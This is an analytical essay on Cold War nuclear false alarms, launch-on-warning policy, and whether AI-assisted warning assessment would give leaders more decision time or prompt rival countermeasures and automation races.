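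Hart and Goldwater list four occasions in 1979 and the first half of 1980 when a possible threat led to a conference of senior officers. The November and June alarms came from faults in computing and communications. The other two involved real objects. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling piece of old rocket for a missile launched off the coast of Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the conference call woke William Odom, the military assistant to the national security adviser, who wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training. Odom recorded in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the possible landing area of one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

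Better classification might have ended those two alarms sooner. But the alarms that showed massive attacks, and so put the most pressure on leaders, came from failures in computers or communications.

Officials disagreed about how dangerous these episodes were. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at every stage. The senators were writing about a decision to launch, which was still several steps away. Congress's audit office, the GAO, testified in 1985 that American forces, which had already begun to move, had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

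According to Robert Gates, later defence secretary, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to tell him that Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was a minute from calling President Carter when Odom rang again to report that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the episode to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

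### Learning from attacks that never happened

Machine learning needs examples, and nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack. Horowitz concludes that designers would have to train warning algorithms on simulated data, which raises the risk of hidden flaws. If the simulation leaves something out, the software may never learn it, and testing on the same simulation won't reveal the gap.

Data on missile launches is plentiful, however. Late in the Cold War, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD*, the American warning centre received data on up to 600 real launches a year. Software could learn what a rocket looks like to a satellite from these launches, and what sunlight and other false signals look like from the thousands of harmless readings. None of this data would show it what hundreds of missiles launched together look like, perhaps with jamming and some sensors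 already destroyed.

Engineers can therefore measure the rate of false alarms much better than the rate of missed attacks. To show with 95 percent confidence that software gives fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 harmless cases, they would need about 30,000 such cases without a false alarm. Collecting that many would take more than 18 years at the 1979 rate of conferences, though engineers could replay old recordings if the sensors had not changed much. To show with the same confidence that the software misses fewer than one attack in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 real attacks without a miss.

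The software may also give each answer a confidence score. For the score to be useful, answers scored at 99 percent should be right 99 times out of 100. Engineers can check this for familiar kinds of launch. With something new, the software may give a high score to the closest pattern it has, even when none of its patterns is correct.

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. More than 600 rockets had already flown from the site, but none as large, according to the blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2005), which suggests that Russian operators may have expected another small one. The rocket's path resembled that of an American Trident missile launched from a submarine. Russian officers had considered that a larger attack might begin with a single missile exploding at high altitude to blind their radars. Software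 trained on small research rockets and Trident tests might well have classified this rocket as a Trident.

Accounts of what followed conflict. President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and a former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) reports these versions along with the doubts of Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, who thinks it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. According to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, the Russian military maintained that the system had stopped the alarm when it should have, but never officially released the details.

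Even so, the case gives some support to automation. A month earlier, Norway had sent a letter giving the type of rocket, the launch site, a launch window of almost four weeks and the areas where each stage would fall. A program that checked every new track against such notices might have matched this one to the letter almost at once, if somebody had entered it. The program would also need to treat a notice as evidence rather than proof, since an attacker could send one too.

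### Deliberate deception

The calculations so far treat errors as accidents, but Horowitz warns that adversaries or third parties might hack warning algorithms or "spoof" them by feeding them false signals. An attacker would choose when to cause a false alarm, and a group that wanted two nuclear powers to fight would choose a crisis, when officers are most ready to believe an alarm. An intruder who altered the merged data could also make several sensors appear to agree, as in the last row of the table.

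A rival planning a real attack could try to hide its missiles from the software, or cause so many false alarms that officers stopped believing them. Senators Hart and Goldwater raised a similar concern after the 1980 false alarms. The crews had handled the false data well, but the senators asked whether they could have handled a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first.

### Ruling an attack out

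Software might save the most time by showing that an alarm is false. In 1979 a program could have compared NORAD's display with the direct sensor data in seconds and alerted every command post to the mismatch at once. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) gives AI's ability to process large amounts of data quickly as a reason it might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks.

People are not a perfect safeguard either. NORAD was testing software on its live warning computers in 1979 because its request for a separate system had failed for lack of funds. It later got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million according to the GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). In June 1980 an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. Some of these alarms came in the middle of the night, when the people judging them were probably tired.

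Horowitz adds that armed forces test their equipment strictly and want it to work. AI is hard to validate, which is one of the main obstacles to its adoption by the American military, so commanders may well refuse to use software they cannot trust. But the GAO, which thought the 1979 and 1980 failures could have been prevented, also accepted that no system could cover every exception.

An independent check could give a president a strong reason to wait, even in a crisis. Suppose one alarm puts the chance of a real attack at 91 percent, and a separate program then examines other sensors and finds nothing. If that program misses only one attack in 1,000, the chance falls to about 1 percent, and the president could learn this within seconds. But engineers can estimate the miss rate only from simulations. If the program would really miss one attack in ten, the chance would still be about 50 percent,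 and officers would have to go on checking while any missiles kept approaching.

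## Did better warning in the Cold War lead to patience or to faster launch?

Between the early 1960s and the early 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union built sensors that gave them far more minutes of warning than software could save today. The United States used the time to make it practical to launch before incoming missiles hit, and it added that option to its war plan in 1979. The Soviet Union, according to Podvig, kept planning to wait for nuclear explosions on its own soil before launching.

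### From fifteen minutes to thirty

American planners worried first about bombers, which take hours to arrive. In 1960 they expected the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radars, to give them enough time to decide and get their own bombers into the air. The first radars for detecting missiles, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, entered service in the early 1960s and gave about 15 minutes' warning. The National Security Archive (2019) calls that a rudimentary ability to launch on warning.

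Some officials hoped from the start that warning would give leaders time to talk. In 1958 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asked for an agreed procedure for deciding on nuclear retaliation. Robert Fearey, a US State Department official, thought that if sensors detected an incoming attack, "there might be time" for the two governments to consult on whether the warning was accurate and whether to launch. In the agreement they reached that June, the governments promised only to decide in light of the circumstances.

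Officials disagreed about how much a government could do in 15 minutes. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) recounts that in July 1960 planners at the National Security Council doubted that the United States would fire missiles it could not recall on the basis of a sensor report alone. They wanted a network of bomb alarms to report actual explosions. In 1961 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a senator that 15 minutes was enough to assess the warning, convene the president and his advisers, send the order, and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. Burr questions this because the early liquid-fuelled missiles could take up to 15 minutes just to launch.

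McNamara thought launching on warning was possible but did not want to do it. A witness recalled that he was furious when General Bernard Schriever argued that infrared satellites would allow the country to launch on warning. He told Schriever that it would never happen while he and Kennedy were in office, even if the alternative was a force of 10,000 missiles. In August 1962 he rejected the Air Force's plan to deploy the satellites because he thought that they cost too much and duplicated other systems, and that stronger silos had made early warning less important.

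The Defense Support Program satellites came into use in the early 1970s. They detected missiles at launch, which increased the warning time for a Soviet ICBM attack to nearly 30 minutes.

The extra 15 minutes mattered greatly to whether launch on warning could work. Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas estimated that the military needed 15 minutes to send and carry out a launch order. That would have used up all of the radar warning, leaving no time to assess the attack. Blair, who was a launch officer in the early 1970s, called the estimate out of date and said launching took three minutes at most.

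The think tank RAND calculated in 1975 that the missiles would be at high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. If assessment took three minutes and the briefing half a minute, as in the earlier examples, a president would have had four and a half minutes to decide with radar alone and about 19 with satellites. The satellite figure is close to the "about 20 minutes" that Commander James Martin described to a panel of government advisers in the early 1970s.

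### How the option entered the war plan

In 1968, planners at Strategic Air Command worried about a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above American silos to keep the missiles from launching. They concluded that firing on warning was the best military response but was "politically unacceptable". They expected the objections to weaken once the country had new warning systems and streamlined procedures for getting a decision from the president. Safety rules and crew checklists would also have to change.

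Sensor accuracy also affected the political argument. In 1969 opponents of missile defence, including Senator Albert Gore Sr., suggested launching on warning as another way to protect the missiles. The White House wanted to discredit the idea as "dangerous and irresponsible". A briefing for Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, said that half the initial reports from one type of radar were false, but that the new satellites might give only one false alarm a year, which made the proposal look less reckless.

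Harold Brown, then a member of the American arms control delegation, suggested in 1970 that the United States should be able to launch on "unambiguous" warning without adopting this as its doctrine. He reasoned that the possibility alone would make a Soviet attack on the silos risky. K. Wayne Smith, a member of Kissinger's staff, objected that in a crisis this possibility could lead either side to act rashly.

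Brown's distinction shaped much of what followed. In 1975 the RAND analysts recommended developing the ability to launch after an attack assessment because it would help deter an attack, but they argued against announcing such a policy. They did not think saving the ICBMs was important enough to justify a commitment to launch. At a National Security Council meeting that December, Kissinger and Pentagon leaders preferred to leave Moscow uncertain about whether the United States would launch this way. Around the same time, the Air Force planned to demonstrate the capability by firing a Minuteman, the main American ICBM, from California in response to a satellite warning. The deputy defense secretary cancelled the test.

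When Brown became President Carter's defense secretary, he supported putting the option in the war plan. But in 1978 Pentagon analysts wrote that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". They also thought that a launch within minutes would require a way to transfer authority quickly if communications with the president failed. A later targeting review accepted the option only as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence until the missiles were less vulnerable.

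On 1 October 1979 an option to launch only Minuteman missiles was added to the plan. Officials called it "launch under attack". The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined this the same way as "launch on warning", but Strategic Air Command sometimes used the newer term for a launch that waited for further confirmation.

Odom wanted the option removed. He argued that the sensors were not good enough to show that the ICBMs were under attack, and that many of the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. The physicist Richard Garwin later made a similar point in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin, 1987* (1987). He said that if the Soviet Union had struck first, it would be ready to fire its remaining missiles as soon as the Americans launched, and an American ICBM would take 30 minutes to reach them. His argument suggests that launching the Minutemen to save them might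 achieve little, even if every sensor was accurate.

President Carter's 1980 nuclear weapons directive called for prepared options for launch on warning, but did not make it American policy. President Reagan's directive said that the country would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", while leaving Soviet planners unsure what the United States would do.

Training for launch on warning began before it was policy. Blair recalled practising it a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, as the satellites came into use. That was at least five years before the option entered the plan.

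### Did the satellites cause the change?

The sequence of events and some of the documents support the view that the satellites encouraged faster launch. Strategic Air Command's planners expected better warning to make a quick launch more acceptable, and State Department intelligence officials saw the new sensors as giving the president a choice other than riding out an attack. But Schriever had wanted the satellites partly because they would make it possible to launch on warning, so the wish to launch faster also helped bring about the better warning.

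The strongest evidence for a different cause is that officials nearly always justified the option to launch on warning by pointing to the vulnerability of missile silos. In 1970 Paul Nitze, a former deputy defense secretary, feared that the Soviet Union would put several accurate warheads on each of its largest missiles. The United States could then acquire a first-strike capability of its own, launch on warning, or abandon land-based missiles and rely on submarines. Nitze thought launching on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but accepted that the country might be forced into it.

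Worry about the silos grew during the 1970s. Early in the decade, the Defense Department expected them to be vulnerable by the mid-1970s, while intelligence analysts saw no problem until later. *Insuring Survivability* (1980) quotes Brown's annual report for fiscal 1981, in which he predicted that the Soviet Union would be able to put most American silos at risk within a year or two.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981) also compared launching early with other ways of protecting a new ICBM. It found that launch under attack was the only option in which command, control and communications drove the cost. That option depended on warning and a quick order, while the others relied on hiding, moving or defending the missile.

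The 1960s provide a rough test of the two explanations. In 1962 McNamara thought the silos were strong enough, and he rejected both the satellites and the policy. In 1968 the military thought the silos were vulnerable but expected to need better warning before politicians would agree to a fast launch. The United States did not have both the satellites and the fear for its silos until the 1970s, when the option entered the plan. This suggests that warning was necessary but not sufficient. The test is weak because the date when the military first believed it could launch on warning is still secret, and Blair thought the ability developed gradually.

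Neither explanation accounts for how quickly the missiles themselves could launch. In October 1962, a decade before the satellites entered service, the Air Force told President Kennedy that its first 20 Minutemen could launch within 30 seconds once they were on normal alert. Military planners wanted speed because many of their targets, such as Soviet bomber bases and missile sites, had to be destroyed before the Soviet Union could use them.

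Launch under attack was first justified as a way to protect vulnerable missiles, but it also grew because of target lists. During the 1980s planners added bombers and submarine-launched missiles to what had been a Minuteman-only option, even though submarines at sea did not need to fire early. According to Blair's history, Strategic Air Command had argued that Minutemen alone could not meet the war plan's objectives.

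### Why Soviet warning led to a different plan

The Soviet Union settled on its strategy before its warning system was complete. In the late 1960s, its missile designers fought bitterly over the missiles' purpose, in a dispute participants called the "small civil war". A high-level commission recommended riding out an attack and then retaliating, according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. The government considered launch on warning but rejected it. Soviet planners expected many of their missiles to survive an attack because American missiles in the 1970s were not accurate enough to disarm the country.

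The dates in the table for the Soviet systems come from Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*.

| System | Entered service | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| US missile-warning radars | Early 1960s | About 15 minutes' warning |
| US infrared satellites | Early 1970s | Nearly 30 minutes' warning of ICBMs |
| First two Soviet warning radars | August 1970 | Probably warning for Moscow's missile defences |
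| Wider Soviet radar network | October 1976 and January 1979 | Coverage of more directions of attack |
| Soviet infrared satellites | Limited use in 1978, full duty in 1982 | Detection soon after launch from US territory, but not from submarines |

Soviet engineers did not propose a combined system of radars and satellites that could support launch on warning until about 1972. Even then, satellites gave Soviet leaders much less extra time than they gave American leaders. Soviet radars stood close to the targets they protected, so they detected missiles late and could not confirm a satellite report until then.

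Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, calculated American and Russian warning times for the forces of the mid-2000s. In most cases the United States would have confirmation of a Russian attack from both satellites and radar 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might have confirmation of an American attack only 15 to 17 minutes before impact, or even 10. American submarines could also fire from closer range, with flight times of 15 minutes or less. These figures postdate the Cold War, but the geography had changed little.

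Soviet engineers designed a procedure that let leaders respond to a warning without launching. In peacetime the forces physically could not carry out a launch order. After an alarm, the top political and military leaders would hold a conference call and could send a "preliminary command" that made it possible to transmit such an order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Leaders could still decide not to respond, for example if a single missile seemed to be an accident. Because the preliminary command committed them to nothing irreversible, they could send it on fairly uncertain evidence. The command also allowed a reserve command post to order a launch, under strict conditions, if the leaders died before they could order one.

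In the early 1980s the Soviet Union moved towards a faster response, which Podvig calls launch from under attack. The order would still wait for the first explosions, but missiles could take off while the attack continued. To allow this, engineers hardened the missiles so that they could launch even after a warhead had hit a neighbouring silo. The forces that waited longest could expect heavy losses. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

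American officials could easily mistake this force for one built to launch on warning, because a force that launches only after nuclear explosions also needs fast missiles. Podvig estimates that Soviet ICBMs could launch within two and a half to three minutes after a nuclear strike, including a 90-second pause for its immediate effects to pass. Brzezinski told Carter that as much as 70 percent of the Soviet ICBM force might be able to launch in about three minutes, and connected this with Soviet efforts to improve early warning.

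Experts disagree about how far the Soviet Union relied on waiting. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to its posture as its sensors improved. Dvorkin (2015) lists first strike, launch on warning and retaliation as the types of nuclear strike that emerged from the Cold War confrontation. Even Podvig (1994), in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, described early-warning satellites as vital for launch on warning in both countries. His later view draws partly on interviews with Gennady Khromov, who had worked on Soviet missile programmes. Few Soviet documents on the subject are public, so the claim that Moscow would have waited is much less certain than the history of the American option.

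Russia's recent doctrine mentions launch on warning more openly. The 2020 version allows nuclear use once Russia has "reliable data" on a ballistic missile attack, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks that Russia may intend these statements to keep attackers uncertain, and that it probably still prefers to wait because its geography has not changed.

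The Soviet case shows that a country can build warning sensors without planning to launch as soon as they report an attack. The Soviet Union made this choice partly because its warning left so little time. With American geography and 25 minutes of reliable warning, its leaders might have chosen differently.

### Weapons that allowed leaders to wait

Better warning could make a launch faster and still leave the leader time to decide. Under Positive Control, a system Eisenhower approved in 1958, nuclear-armed bombers could take off and circle near the Arctic until they received orders to attack or return. Burr points out that no such system was possible for ICBMs, because nobody could call them back. Reagan's directive kept this distinction by requiring the United States to be ready to launch its bombers on warning, but to avoid an irrevocable reliance on launching its missiles on warning.

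Bombers gave leaders time to decide after a warning because they could take off without committing to an attack and return if the warning proved false. Launching them could still alarm the other side, especially if they orbited near its territory.

Submarines reduced the need to launch quickly in another way. The United States keeps their missiles on high alert too, but the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) sees no comparable pressure to launch them on warning. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), American officials have usually argued for retaliating after an attack rather than launching on warning. Yet launch on warning stayed in American plans because the country kept its silos and the targets assigned to them.

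Britain and France came to rely mainly on submarines and did not build their deterrents around launching on warning. Podvig's 2006 study found that only the United States and the Soviet Union had deployed full systems of radars and satellites to detect a missile attack. The British and French example shows that nuclear deterrence does not require a leader to decide before impact. It does not prove that a superpower would have accepted the same arrangement, because Britain and France had smaller arsenals and less ambitious targets.

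China may be moving the other way. For decades it planned to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating. In recent years the US Defense Department has reported that China is developing an "early-warning counterstrike" posture, its version of launch on warning. It has also built warning satellites and hundreds of new missile silos. As in the American case, the sensors and the fixed missiles arrived close together, so it is impossible to tell from the timing alone which is driving the change.

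### How far the analogy carries

The Cold War systems provided warning where there had been none, or doubled the existing warning time. AI would mostly shorten the time it takes to interpret warnings from existing sensors. American satellites added about 15 minutes of warning, while software could cut no more than three minutes from the preliminary assessment Blair describes. The United States can already launch on warning, so saving three minutes would not give it a new option in the way the satellites did.

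Saving a little time could matter more to a country that has less of it. Suppose Russia had confirmation ten minutes before impact, and needed three minutes for assessment, half a minute for the briefing and three minutes to launch. Its leader would have three and a half minutes to decide. Software that cut the assessment to one minute would raise that to five and a half. These are mostly American timings applied to Russia, but they show how a saving too small to change American plans might make launch on warning look more practical elsewhere.

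The satellites also supplied new evidence that could contradict a false report from another source. This happened in November 1979, a few weeks after Odom had criticised the sensors. Software that processes the same satellite and radar data faster cannot provide such an independent check. The Cold War record therefore provides little evidence about whether AI would be accurate enough to trust.

In 1970, after successful tests of the new satellites, a Pentagon panel still thought that perhaps no president could be sure an attack was under way until nuclear explosions were confirmed. Part of the problem was getting convincing information to the president, and developers of assessment software are trying to solve much the same problem. If they succeeded, a more confident president might dismiss a false alarm sooner, but might also be more willing to launch before the first explosion.

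In the 2006 study, Podvig argued that the second effect could outweigh the first. As Russia's warning system decayed after the Soviet collapse, its operators probably trusted it less, and he thought this made them safer. An upgrade might raise their confidence by more than it improved the system. The trade-off is simple:

Mistaken launches = false alarms × chance that leaders launch on a false alarm

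If software halved the number of false alarms but made leaders three times as likely to act on each one, the risk of acting on a false alarm would rise by half. Podvig measured neither number, so this example shows only how an improvement could backfire. He thought a sudden upgrade would be especially dangerous because operators would have no chance to learn from experience how far to trust it. Running the software alongside the old procedures for several years would avoid some of that danger.

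Strategic Air Command's planners hoped in 1968 to streamline decisions, which is probably the closest Cold War parallel to AI. In mid-1981, according to the National Security Archive, Pentagon officials examined whether the United States could launch under attack if Soviet submarines struck its command system first. Even with American forces on high alert, the attacks would reach the command system only 3.5 minutes after the first missile left the water. That was too little time to assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order with any combination of equipment and procedures.

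This weakness gave the Reagan administration an important reason to improve command and communications. Defence officials wanted a faster process so that the launch option would work. In their scenario, a minute saved in assessment would have been used to launch the missiles, because the president had no spare time.

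## How would a rival respond to faster warning?

In the invented example, faster assessment raised a leader's decision time from 10 minutes to 13. If the rival then cuts its missiles' flight time from 30 minutes to 25, the leader has 8 minutes with the software and would have 5 without it. Automation has therefore reduced decision time by two minutes, from 10 to 8, if the rival sped up its missiles because of the software, but has added three minutes if the rival would have done so anyway.

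### Ways to take the minutes back

Faster missiles are only one option. The table starts from the 13 minutes and shows what each countermove might do, again with invented figures.

| Rival's move | Change in the time budget | Minutes left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Flatter flight paths, or submarines closer to shore | F falls from 30 to 25 | 8 |
| Flight paths that radar detects late | d rises for the second sensor | 13 on satellite data alone; none if officers wait for radar |
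| Attack on warning satellites | d rises from 2 to 10 | 5 |
| Attack on communications | c and x each rise by 2 | 9 |
| Decoys and false signals | a rises from 2 to 6 | 9 |
| Automating its own warning | None directly | 13 |

A ballistic missile normally climbs high into space before it falls on its target. On a depressed trajectory it flies lower, covers less distance and arrives sooner. Submarine-launched missiles flown this way could reach bomber bases about 2,000 kilometres away, and possibly 3,000, according to *Depressed trajectory SLBMs* (Gronlund and Wright, 1992). They could arrive in about the time that bombers need to escape or ICBMs need to launch.

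The CIA doubted that the Soviet Union would try this. Its memorandum *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) estimated that the SS-N-8, a Soviet submarine missile, took about 13 minutes to fly its shortest normal range of 2,300 kilometres. Even a flatter flight of 1,850 kilometres would have taken more than nine minutes, because the missile had to sight a star on the way to correct its course. The submarines also needed four to seven minutes to fire all their missiles, so the first launches would have given warning of the rest. The submarines would have risked detection by moving close enough to attack, and detection could have given American bombers time to disperse before the attack began.

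A hypersonic glider rides a rocket to high speed and then glides through the upper atmosphere. *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) compares a glider with a ballistic missile launched on the same rocket. Over intercontinental distances, the glider was a little faster than the missile on its usual high arc, but slower than the missile on a flatter, "depressed" trajectory. Infrared satellites would detect the launch and most of the glide, because air friction heats the vehicle to well over 1,000 degrees. Ground radar would not detect the glider until it was within a few hundred kilometres, because the curve of the Earth hides anything flying that low.

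After gliding 6,000 kilometres, the modelled vehicle has slowed to about three kilometres a second, so a radar near the target would detect it two or three minutes before impact, too late to order a launch. Unless the glider passed another radar on the way, officers who insisted on both satellite and radar evidence would have no time to decide, however fast their software was. The glider barely changes F, but it makes it very hard for a state that wants to launch before impact to follow the American two-sensor rule.

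A rival could also attack the sensors. China tested an anti-satellite weapon in 2007 and India did so in 2019. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a group of essays published in 2026, says that armed forces also have an incentive to corrupt the data an opponent's AI relies on. If the satellites stopped working, officers would have to wait for radar. The faster software would still save three minutes, leaving the leader five minutes to decide instead of two. But the attacker would lose some surprise, because the loss of a satellite would alert the defender.

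Decoys and false signals could erase more of the time saved. If they made the software's answer uncertain, officers would have to check it by hand. In the table this takes six minutes, one more than the assessment took without the software.

If the rival automates its own warning, the leader still has the same amount of time to decide, but may have less time to stop a mistake on the other side. A rival that assesses a threat sooner may act on a false alarm before anyone can telephone to explain it.

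### Would the rival have done it anyway?

To judge whether a countermove cancels the benefit of automation, one has to compare two probabilities. Let p₁ be the chance that the rival shortens its flight times if the leader's country automates, and p₀ the chance if it does not. If the software saves s minutes and the rival's move removes r minutes, automation adds decision time on average when:

s > r(p₁ − p₀)

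In the example, s is three and r is five, so automation helps on average unless it raises the chance of the rival's move by more than 60 percentage points. If the software saved only one minute, the threshold would be 20 points. If the rival were certain to build faster missiles anyway, p₁ and p₀ would both be 1, so those missiles would not count against automation.

Nobody has measured these probabilities, but states' reactions to each other's missiles and sensors are documented. The best-documented reaction to an opponent's speed began in late 1983, when NATO started deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Burke (2020), in *Analogous Response Redux*, cites estimates that they could reach the Soviet Union in five to eight minutes. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, announced that Soviet weapons at sea would pose an equal threat to the United States. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief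 of the General Staff, promised that these weapons would match the NATO missiles, stressing above all how quickly they would reach their targets.

In January 1984 newspapers reported an old Soviet cruise-missile submarine off the American east coast. By February as many as three modern Delta-class ballistic-missile submarines were in the western Atlantic, far from their usual Arctic patrols. That December a British minister confirmed to Parliament that the Soviet Union had put more missile submarines off the American coast (Hansard, 1984).

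Soviet Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov said that Soviet submarines could now strike American targets in ten minutes. *Soviet nuclear subs placed off US coast, USSR says*, in The Christian Science Monitor, gave the same flight time for a Pershing II missile to reach the Soviet Union. The CIA had estimated that the shortest normal flight of the SS-N-8 missile, carried by Delta submarines, was 13 minutes, so Ustinov may have been counting older submarines or exaggerating.

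The extra patrols probably took little time away from an American president. Time magazine reported that five older Yankee-class submarines, with 16 missiles each, were already patrolling near American shores. A president's deadline depends on which missile already in place could arrive soonest, and for coastal targets such as Washington, that missile was probably on one of the Yankees. Burke thinks the Deltas did put bomber bases in the central United States under a more immediate threat. They were also easier for the US Navy to find in their new position, and Burke concludes that the patrols' purpose was mainly political. The patrols ended in 1986, a year before the two countries signed a treaty eliminating the Pershings and their Soviet counterparts.

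The episode shows that a government may accept military disadvantages to match an opponent's missile flight time, and can do so within weeks if it already has the submarines. It is weak evidence that faster warning would provoke the same reaction, because Moscow was responding to a faster missile.

Satellites gave the United States about 15 more minutes of warning in the early 1970s, and the newest Soviet submarines then moved further away. Their SS-N-8 missile, which entered service in 1973, had a range of 7,800 kilometres, so they could threaten the United States from waters near the Soviet Union. The CIA attributed this to the Soviet wish to protect the submarines from American anti-submarine forces. The older Yankee-class submarines kept patrolling close to the American coast, so the shortest flight time did not rise. Still, if better warning reliably provoked faster attacks, Soviet designers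 would probably have put more effort into speed after the satellites arrived. In 1982 the CIA saw no sign of a Soviet programme to fly submarine missiles on depressed trajectories, which would have shortened their flight time.

Russia has publicly linked its newer weapons to a different concern, US missile defences. President Vladimir Putin told the Russian parliament in March 2018 that Russia had kept working on new weapons since the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences, according to TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*. The Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears* lists the Avangard hypersonic glider and the Sarmat ICBM among the weapons he described.

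Putin had political reasons to blame Washington, but some of the designs fit his explanation. Brookings' *Putin on the nukes* describes an animation in his speech of a Sarmat flying over the South Pole to avoid American defences. That route is much longer than the Arctic route, so the missile would take longer to arrive. A country interested only in speed could put ballistic missiles on depressed trajectories instead of building gliders.

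Tracy and Wright suggest that the Pentagon also pursues gliders to protect its budget and to avoid falling behind an opponent in any class of weapon. This supports the view that militaries often build fast missiles for reasons that have little to do with an opponent's warning. But a military that copies its rivals' weapons without much regard for performance might copy their warning software too.

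China is the most important current case because it may be adding AI to its new warning system. Erickson (2025), summarising a Pentagon report, writes that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds of launch and that an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. The same report estimated that China had loaded more than 100 silos with missiles very likely meant for a fast counterstrike, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025).

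Researchers linked to the Chinese military have worked on machine learning that merges data from several sensors to identify missiles faster, as Richter and Tom (2026) report in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. Several Chinese analysts hope AI will give leaders more time to decide, much as Horowitz does. Richter and Tom worry that a merged result would hide whether two kinds of sensor agreed. They think China probably has no firm two-sensor rule, although they cannot be sure. They also think China is unlikely to automate retaliation.

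Little of this looks like a reaction to American software. Erickson (2021) notes that China considered launch on warning in the 1970s and 1980s, but its warning systems proved unreliable. Chinese planners have long wanted to react quickly because their arsenal was small and they feared losing it in a first strike. New sensors and AI may be making that aim practical, in which case p₀ was already high.

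A rival would also find it hard to respond to faster assessment because it can observe satellites and missile tests, but not how long officers spend assessing a warning. This secrecy could make matters worse, since a rival that hears boasts about AI in nuclear command might plan for the software to save much more time than it does.

### When both sides automate

Even if neither country shortens its missiles' flight times, each may automate its warning because it expects the other to. Whether this is a harmful race depends on what each country wants. In the table, countries A and B each choose whether to automate. The scores are invented and rank the outcomes for A from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). B's ranking is the same with the roles reversed.

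| Choices | Race | Mistrust | Shared safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither automates | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Only A automates | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Only B automates | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both automate | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma. In this case, both countries have vulnerable silos, and the one with faster warning could launch its missiles in time while the slower one would lose its own. If B does not automate, A scores 4 by automating and 3 by holding back. If B does automate, A scores 2 by automating and 1 by holding back. So A automates regardless of what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 2, although each would have scored 3 if neither had automated.

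In the second column, each country prefers not to automate as long as the other doesn't, perhaps because both distrust the software. Each would automate only for fear of being slower. If A thinks B is as likely to automate as not, A's average score is 2.5 either way. If A thinks B is more likely to hold back, A will hold back too, so reassurance could prevent a race.

The third column describes the reply of people who expect automation to make nuclear war less likely. If the software reduces mistakes, B benefits when A automates, because a mistaken launch by A would be aimed at B. Both countries automate, and both are glad the other did. An outsider who saw both automate their warning could not tell from that alone whether the first column or the third described them. A better test would be whether both would accept a reliable agreement to stop.

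The same reasoning gives a rival a motive not to shorten its missiles' flight times. A leader with 8 minutes instead of 13 may be more likely to launch on a false alarm, and the rival would be the target. Shortening the flight makes sense only if the rival fears such a mistake less than it values being able to destroy the leader's forces on the ground, or to threaten to do so. Some governments may well make that choice, and in 1984 Soviet leaders were willing to advertise that they could strike within ten minutes.

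A country that is confident its submarines would survive an attack has less reason to care who can assess a warning faster. Its best choice may be not to automate even if its rival does, in which case the two would not race to automate.

Horowitz points out that fears of a "race to the bottom" on safety assume governments will feel pressure to use algorithms before they are ready. He thinks even the United States and China share an interest in avoiding accidental war, and suggests talks, common norms and possibly an agreement on human involvement in early warning. He also proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. He modelled it on the Cold War agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships.

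These measures would work best in the second column, where each country mainly needs to believe that the other is holding back. They would help less in the first, where each country would gain by breaking a promise the other had kept and the breach would be hidden in software. Limits on missiles are easier to check. Gronlund and Wright proposed restricting how low submarine missiles could fly in tests, and the CIA had been highly confident that it would detect Soviet tests of missiles on depressed trajectories. Governments worried about losing decision time might therefore make more progress by agreeing on flight times than on software.

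### When one side's precaution becomes the other's evidence

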